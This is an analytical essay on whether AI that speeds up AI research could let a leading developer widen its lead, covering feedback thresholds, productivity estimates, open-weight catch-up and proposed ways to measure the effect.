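If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a leader might pull away without buying any more chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating while compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1

where r is the return to research, e is how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. They take r as 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. They take c as 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

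Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which seems too little for the feedback to sustain itself. That would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

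However, the threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, r roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

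Estimates also differ on how much faster labour would speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. If the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of labour, a tenfold gain in labour multiplies it by about 1.5 on Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 on Redwood's. On Anthropic's estimate, a rival gains less from having a larger supply of AI labour, but a small group also gains less from any AI labour it can hire.

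### How a lead could widen

A developer can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access to it. In a 2025 essay that Whitfill and Wu quote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader and both developers advance at the same speed. The leader then builds a model that doubles its research speed, and keeps the model private. The table shows the position a year later, depending on when the follower gets a model that doubles its own research speed.

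| When the follower gets equal help | Gap, in months of progress at the old speed | Lag, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 8 | 4 |
| After 6 months | 10 | 5 |
| Not within the year | 16 | 8 |

In the first row, the follower is still four months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled because the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time. This case is optimistic for the follower, since with fewer chips it could run fewer agents and would probably gain less speed.

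Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research. Existing chips could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and the first developer to reach this point might build dramatically better systems within months. They accept that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow progress, but expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs.

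This way around the shortage may not work under Whitfill and Wu's second version of the production function. If a developer also uses more efficient algorithms to train better frontier models, testing an idea near the frontier takes as large a share of its compute as before. A follower can still benefit, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at a level the leaders have already passed.

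The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) affects the leader and a small group in similar ways. If σ is above 1, a small group can use labour to make up for missing chips, but the leader might also keep accelerating on the chips it has. If σ is below 1, compute limits both, which makes runaway progress very unlikely, but the leader stays ahead as long as it has more compute.

### How a lead could close

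The leading companies are less likely to keep their lead if open-weight models acquire the same research skills as closed models within months. Open-weight models have recently taken about four months to match closed models' general capabilities, and somewhat longer to match their hacking skills. A group that downloaded an open-weight model with these research skills would have an AI engineer nearly as good as those at the leading companies, although it could run fewer copies.

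Agents may be particularly useful for catching up, because a follower can get far by reproducing what others have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark for reproducing results, on which AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing results is much easier than the open-ended research that Kirgis and colleagues tested, but it is much of what a newcomer has to do before attempting anything original.

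The lead could also close if the benefits of automation run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that some algorithms are close to a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, even a perfect researcher can only double its speed. Agents might find most such improvements quickly and then struggle with ideas that are harder to test. The leader would progress quickly at first, and followers could catch up once it slowed down.

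Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. The models' scores come from people's votes on which of two answers they prefer, so they are only an indirect guide to research ability.

### What to watch for

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but consider it expensive, so they suggest varying only AI labour, or asking managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The production function implies that the effect of doubling labour would be similar enough across values of σ to be hard to distinguish in noisy data. If the two inputs are in balance and equally weighted, doubling labour raises research effort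 by 47 per cent when σ is 2.58 and by 33 per cent when σ is 0.5. Ten times as much labour raises effort 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58 but only 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5. Laboratories could test an increase of that size by running ten times as many AI agents, though few could hire ten times as many people for an experiment.

To see whether private use is widening the lead, evaluators would need to compare the best open-weight model with the best model in use inside a leading company, and measure the lag from the date the company began using its model. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could make this comparison possible. If the capability gap grows while open-weight models stay a few months behind public releases, the leading companies are probably extending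 their lead.

Researchers could also repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues with open-weight models. If closed models start writing papers that the original authors accept, and open-weight models follow a few months later, small groups will have access to research judgement as well as engineering. Giving the same agent different amounts of compute for experiments would then show how much that judgement helps a group with few chips.
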